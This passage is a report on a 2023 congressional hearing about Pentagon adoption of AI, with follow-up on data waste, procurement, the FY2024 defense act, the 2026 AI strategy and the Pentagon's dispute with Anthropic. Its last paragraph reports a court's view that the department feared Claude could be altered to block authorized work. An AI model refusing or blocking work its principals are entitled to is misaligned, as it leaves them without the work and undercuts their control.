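Kitchen also wrote that the proposed Act and other European technology rules were "already" harming American companies. The Act did not enter into force until August 1, 2024, more than a year after he testified, so any harm it had caused by then can only have come from anticipation of it.

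Its hardest requirements are not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, which had been due to start that August. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amending law describes the burden of compliance as "heavier than expected" and makes some requirements easier for smaller companies to meet.

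This only partly supports Kitchen's complaint about cost. The law attributes the burden to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time, and contains no general objection to how prescriptive the Act is. It also adds a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

In his written statement, Kitchen proposed more regulation, in the form of "common guidelines and principles" that the United States and its allies would agree on for developing and using generative AI in military applications. He wanted their systems to be compatible and to comply with the laws of war. The AI Act could not supply these guidelines because it excludes military AI, so the allies would have to write them elsewhere.

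### "Managed, not solved"

Kitchen sounded most like he was warning against regulation in an exchange about data. Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, asked whether the Pentagon could change how it handles its data by giving orders from the top. After Wang answered, Kitchen offered advice about "mentality." According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, he urged Congress to treat "these difficult challenges" as ones "that have to be managed, not solved." He said the government would miss its opportunity if it held out for an "exquisite solution." He also said that guardrails mattered ("They really do"), but that doing things carefully could not be something "we have to leap over before we begin."

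The Washington Times reported that Kitchen had warned lawmakers to view AI risks as problems to be managed, a view almost everyone shares. It left out his more disputable claim that work should start before the safeguards are ready.

He did not apply this advice to any American rule. Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, described his own bill, which would require federal agencies to be more transparent when AI replaces human decisions about citizens, and then asked where the military stood against its rivals. Kitchen did not comment on the bill. He said that the public conversation about AI focused, legitimately, on its risks, but that he saw a chance to "reassert American dominance." His written statement endorses laws promoting transparency and accountability in a passage about disinformation. It also calls for global norms on how countries develop and use AI.

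The other two witnesses saw less of a trade-off between care and speed. Mahmoudian had said that humans, not AI, should make the decision in lethal cases. Gaetz thought this much oversight would make it hard to use AI on a large scale. Mahmoudian replied that good governance makes large-scale use easier, because an organization that has worked out its standards and procedures can apply them to every new system. She had also told Keating that when the military buys AI, standard evaluations go faster than improvised ones. Her written testimony added that slow purchasing can leave the military with obsolete AI tools, which then need retraining because the data has changed.

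Her argument is convincing for the hundredth maintenance tool, because procedures already exist and the tools are similar. It is less convincing for the first weapon of a new kind, because somebody still has to work out how to test it well. Her experience was in business, and she gave no military example of governance speeding anything up.

Wang wanted the Pentagon to require testing as "a standard part of the procurement process" for every AI system its programs planned to use. This would also be good business for Scale AI, which was building a platform to evaluate large language models for the DEF CON hacker conference. When Gaetz asked what the core principles of such testing would be, Wang replied in writing that he looked forward to helping create a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework, but he named no principles. Khanna asked whether some AI should require special clearance, as nuclear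 technology does, and Wang said the existing rules for classified data might be enough.

Wang's proposal may conflict with Kitchen's advice, depending on what Kitchen meant by "begin." If he meant research and early trials, the Pentagon could start at once and still test everything before using it. If he meant putting systems into service, a compulsory test is the kind of hurdle he warned about. He never told the subcommittee which safeguards had to come first. Software that plans truck routes can reasonably go into service with some flaws and improve with use, but a weapon that chooses its own targets can't, at least under the laws of war that he cited. Kitchen would probably have agreed, but his advice to Ryan didn't distinguish between the two, and no member asked him to.

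## What did the hearing say about the Pentagon, and what came of it?

Kitchen wanted the Pentagon to start using AI before every safeguard was ready, but he said little about what was holding it back. The other two witnesses went into more detail. Wang thought the Pentagon was wasting its data. Mahmoudian thought it bought AI too slowly and needed to teach its staff how to use AI responsibly.

### The wasted data

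Wang said that most of the Pentagon's 22 terabytes of data a day goes to waste. When Gaetz asked what to do about this, Wang said that hard drives that come off military equipment often get recorded over or end up in a closet.

Even when a drive survives, its data is not much use for AI at first. According to *Data is “Ammo in AI Warfare”*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief about Wang's testimony, someone has to collect the data, check it for accuracy, select what suits the project and label it. Labeling drone video, for example, can mean marking every truck in thousands of frames so that a system learns to recognize trucks. The column adds that the Pentagon had hundreds of separate databases, most of which lacked the common coding AI would need to work across them.

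Wang's remedy was a central data repository, which Congress had already told the CDAO to set up. When Slotkin asked what he would do if he were king for a day, Wang said he would set up the repository, then plan how to fill it and label the contents. He said this would take years. Ryan doubted that orders from the top would be enough. Wang agreed and said the person holding the hard drive also has to understand how valuable its data is.

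If Wang's figure is right, a lack of storage can't explain much of this waste, because by 2023 a single large hard drive could hold 22 terabytes. But the figure may well be too low. Wang sometimes applied it to the whole department and once only to its "fleet of military hardware," and he didn't tell the members what it included. He also told LaLota that the Pentagon produces more data than the Chinese military "by orders of magnitude," without explaining how he knew. His argument doesn't really depend on either claim, though, because data that is scattered, secret and unlabeled is hard to use however much of it there is.

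The Pentagon was more positive. The day after the hearing, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks marked the CDAO's first anniversary by saying that cleaner datasets were already helping AI detect particular targets at sea, according to The Cipher Brief. Hicks and Wang could both be right, since the department could do well on a few chosen problems and still discard most of the data it records.

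### What Wang asked for, and what he sold

The repository was part of Wang's five-point plan. He also wanted more spending on AI, testing of every AI system, new flagship projects and AI training for the Pentagon's workforce. His company already had business in most of these areas, as he told the subcommittee.

| Wang's proposal | What Scale AI was already doing |
|---|---|
| A central repository of labeled data | Labeling and preparing data for the government |
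| Testing of every AI system | Building an evaluation platform for the DEF CON hacker conference |
| New flagship projects | Working on the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program and supplying Donovan, its decision-support system |
| Training for the workforce | Running an AI center in St. Louis that had created more than 300 jobs |

Donovan, an example of what he hoped the military would buy, is a large language model that reads reports, maps and databases and answers an officer's questions about them. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical scenario from a demonstration on the company's website, in which a Navy officer asks about any unusual ship movements in the past 48 hours. Donovan finds one suspicious vessel and calculates when a satellite could next photograph it. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), a deal for Donovan with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps that May made Scale the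 first AI company to have a large language model running on a classified network.

Wang's company earns money by fixing the data problem he described, but the Pentagon's own AI chief later agreed with him about it. His financial interest is a better reason for caution where his evidence was thin. For example, he presented the St. Louis center as a contribution to training the Pentagon's workforce, but the jobs he described there were for data labelers and machine learning engineers, which isn't evidence that any soldiers had learned to use AI.

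Wang said that the Pentagon had begun no new flagship "pathfinder" project since Project Maven in 2017. When Maven began, intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its engineers built software to go through the footage and alert analysts when something of interest appeared, as Stanley (2026) explains in *Written Statement for the Record*. The Pentagon had hundreds of smaller AI projects by the time of the hearing, so Wang's claim depends on what counts as a pathfinder. Gallagher asked him why none had followed Maven, but the same question also covered the wasted data, and Wang answered only the part about data.

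### Buying, training and managing risk

Mahmoudian called slow procurement one of the main obstacles to military AI. Wang was more positive, praising two faster routes the Pentagon already had: Tradewinds, an online marketplace for AI contracts, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. He wanted the rest of the department to buy the same way.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found a related problem less than three weeks earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that many parts of the Pentagon were already buying or using AI, but the department had no overall guidance on how to buy it and no timeline for writing any. The GAO had asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, and some said it was important to settle who owns the software and the data when negotiating the contract. An air base that buys a maintenance tool without securing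 the rights to its data, for instance, may be unable to take that data to a better supplier later. The GAO recommended guidance for the whole department and for each of the three military departments, and the Pentagon agreed.

Mahmoudian's other proposals were about people and procedures. In 2020, the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles that call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Slotkin called them "40,000-foot guidelines." Mahmoudian told Khanna that the next step was to make them practical, beginning with education. She thought training should depend on a person's job. Senior leaders need to know what AI can and can't do, while data scientists need technical instruction, and both need to keep learning as the technology changes.

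Mahmoudian also wanted the Pentagon to manage risk throughout a system's life, from collecting the data to monitoring the finished product. In her written testimony, she pointed to a framework for this from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She wrote that methods for reducing bias, explaining an AI's decisions and protecting privacy already existed, but that developers weren't using them widely. Her claim was more plausible for the smaller prediction systems that businesses had used for years than for large language models. Kitchen's written statement was more accurate on this point, since it listed AI that nobody can explain as a long-term problem.

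Some of her examples did not involve weapons. She wrote that muscle and joint injuries put active-duty soldiers on restricted duty for a total of more than 10 million days a year, and that AI could use data from wearable sensors to spot fatigue before it led to an injury.

### How the press covered it

Most of the coverage focused on Wang. TIME opened with the need to harness military data and compete with China, and quoted him at length. It also examined his interests more closely than the other outlets did, noting that he had cultivated ties to lawmakers who shared his hawkish views and that his patriotic pitch had made him a popular partner for the government. Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (2023) quoted his warning that losing on AI could mean ceding global influence to China. The Washington Times began with the witnesses' message that America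 needed to lead in military AI, and gave Kitchen two short paragraphs, one about managing risks.

C4ISRNET's article led with procurement. Its editors blamed "sluggish" buying in the headline and attributed this view to "experts," but only Mahmoudian had called procurement slow at the hearing, and she had told Keating that the military was outside her expertise. The article also cites the GAO report, which was better evidence.

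Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* was more critical, objecting that the hearing contained no meaningful discussion of whether the military should keep investing in AI weapons at all. It noted that Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign had spent years asking governments to restrict or ban autonomous weapons. Neither group had a witness at the hearing.

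The transcript mostly supports Gizmodo. The hearing came closest to such a discussion when Gaetz asked what it would mean for America, rather than China, to send 100,000 AI robot doctors to poorer countries. Mahmoudian answered that the right amount of oversight depends on the risk. A bad movie recommendation does little harm, she said, but in lethal cases "we do not want the AI to make the decision." She said AI should supply the information and people should make the judgment. That would limit how the military uses AI weapons, but she didn't say whether the military should have them. Gaetz then asked about scale.

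Kim also came close when he asked whether the world needed a treaty. Mahmoudian agreed that the United States should work with its allies but didn't say what a treaty should prohibit, and Kim's time ran out.

Gizmodo's objection does leave out a good part of the witnesses' case, which was about using AI for supply planning, maintenance and injury prevention. The military could still use AI in these ways even if autonomous weapons were completely banned.

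### From the hearing to the next defense bill

The hearing had no formal follow-up apart from Wang's one-sentence replies to Keating and Gaetz. According to the House Armed Services Committee, no member submitted further questions afterwards.

The yearly defense act, which became law on December 22, 2023, addressed the data problem. Section 1521, archived in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C*, lets the head of the CDAO "access and control" data from any part of the Pentagon. This was close to what Wang wanted, but the idea didn't come from the hearing. Both the House and Senate bills included the provision, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, and the House had passed its bill four days before Wang testified.

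The act also has a part devoted to AI. According to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E* (2023), it requires a program that rewards people for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI, a competition to detect and watermark AI-made content, and a study of the weaknesses of military AI. It also requires the Secretary of Defense to write guidance on bias, security and human oversight of autonomous systems. Some of this, too, was probably under way before the hearing. The Senate's version of the bill had left committee a week earlier, and *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) listed its AI provisions on the day of the hearing.

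The subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on March 22, 2024, this time with Pentagon officials as witnesses. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), shows that members had grown impatient. Gallagher said that the policies Congress had passed seemed to have made "little progress." He complained that the secretary's speech at one annual defense conference could almost be copied and pasted from the year before.

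Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why the military was still throwing out data from the most expensive weapons program in its history because it lacked storage. (The transcript has "J-35," evidently a mistake for the F-35 fighter.) Craig Martell, the head of the CDAO, called such data "exhaust," something valuable blown out of the tailpipe, and couldn't say when the waste would stop. Moulton replied that he could fix a full laptop in a couple of hours. The exchange came eight months after Wang's testimony and suggests that the problem he described was real, whether or not his numbers were right.

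Gaetz worried about a problem that the 2023 hearing had largely missed, which was that big defense contractors would claim the data as their own and charge so much that nobody else could use it. A repository won't help much if the Pentagon has no right to share what is in it. Martell said that the data is fundamentally the government's, but that the work of making it usable deserves payment. He wanted contracts to separate the data from the software that uses it, so that other companies could build on the same data.

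Martell had better news about buying: 65 contracts with companies outside the traditional defense industry and 75 with small businesses through Tradewinds, many of them completed in 30 to 60 days. He was more cautious about generative AI, which he thought would help experts do better work but was dangerous when it let novices replace them, because its answers are so hard to check.

The Pentagon was slow to act on the GAO's recommendations. By May 2025, almost two years after the GAO's report, it had published a general strategy for adopting AI, but a framework to help officials with their decisions was still under internal review. The GAO considered its main recommendation only partially addressed, and the three for the military departments remained open.

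### The Pentagon's strategy in 2026

On January 12, 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, released an AI Acceleration Strategy. Stanley, by then the head of the CDAO, described it to the same subcommittee in May. He did not credit the 2023 hearing, but several of his points match what Wang had asked for.

The CDAO had launched seven "pacesetting projects," modeled on Maven. One is developing swarms of partly autonomous drones. Another, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to leading AI models and had reached more than 1.2 million users. The office was also turning an older data system into a War Data Platform, meant to be the "single source of truth" for combat and intelligence. The platform sounds much like Wang's repository. But Stanley didn't say how much of the military's daily data the platform captures, so it is unclear whether most of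 that data is still wasted.

Training seems to have lagged well behind use. GenAI.mil had trained just over 30,000 people, or about 2.5 percent of its users. Other users may have learned elsewhere, but the number is small for a department that both Wang and Mahmoudian had urged to educate its workforce.

The claims about speed are also hard to judge. Stanley said that since July 2025 the CDAO had cut the time for awarding one kind of flexible contract "from years to as little as 45 days." More than a year before that, Martell had described contracts taking 30 to 60 days, so the gain may be smaller than it sounds, unless the two men were talking about different kinds of contract. Stanley also said that Maven's successor had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in that year's war with Iran. He said in one passage that targeting times had fallen "from days into seconds" and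 in another that they had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps of the process, but he didn't explain.

His statement doesn't mention the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which all three parts of Mahmoudian's program depended on. The Nation (2026) similarly argued that the January strategy memo put speed first and gave no real guidance on how to obey the laws of war, leave time for congressional oversight, or coordinate with allies.

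The most open conflict between speed and safeguards was a dispute with Anthropic, whose contracts did not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its timeline from a court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 that its AI contracts had to allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. The two sides disagreed about both what the limits should be and who should set them. Nobody had raised the question of who should set them in 2023, when the witnesses assumed that the Pentagon would write its own rules.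 In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorized and necessary. Anthropic said it was considering further review.
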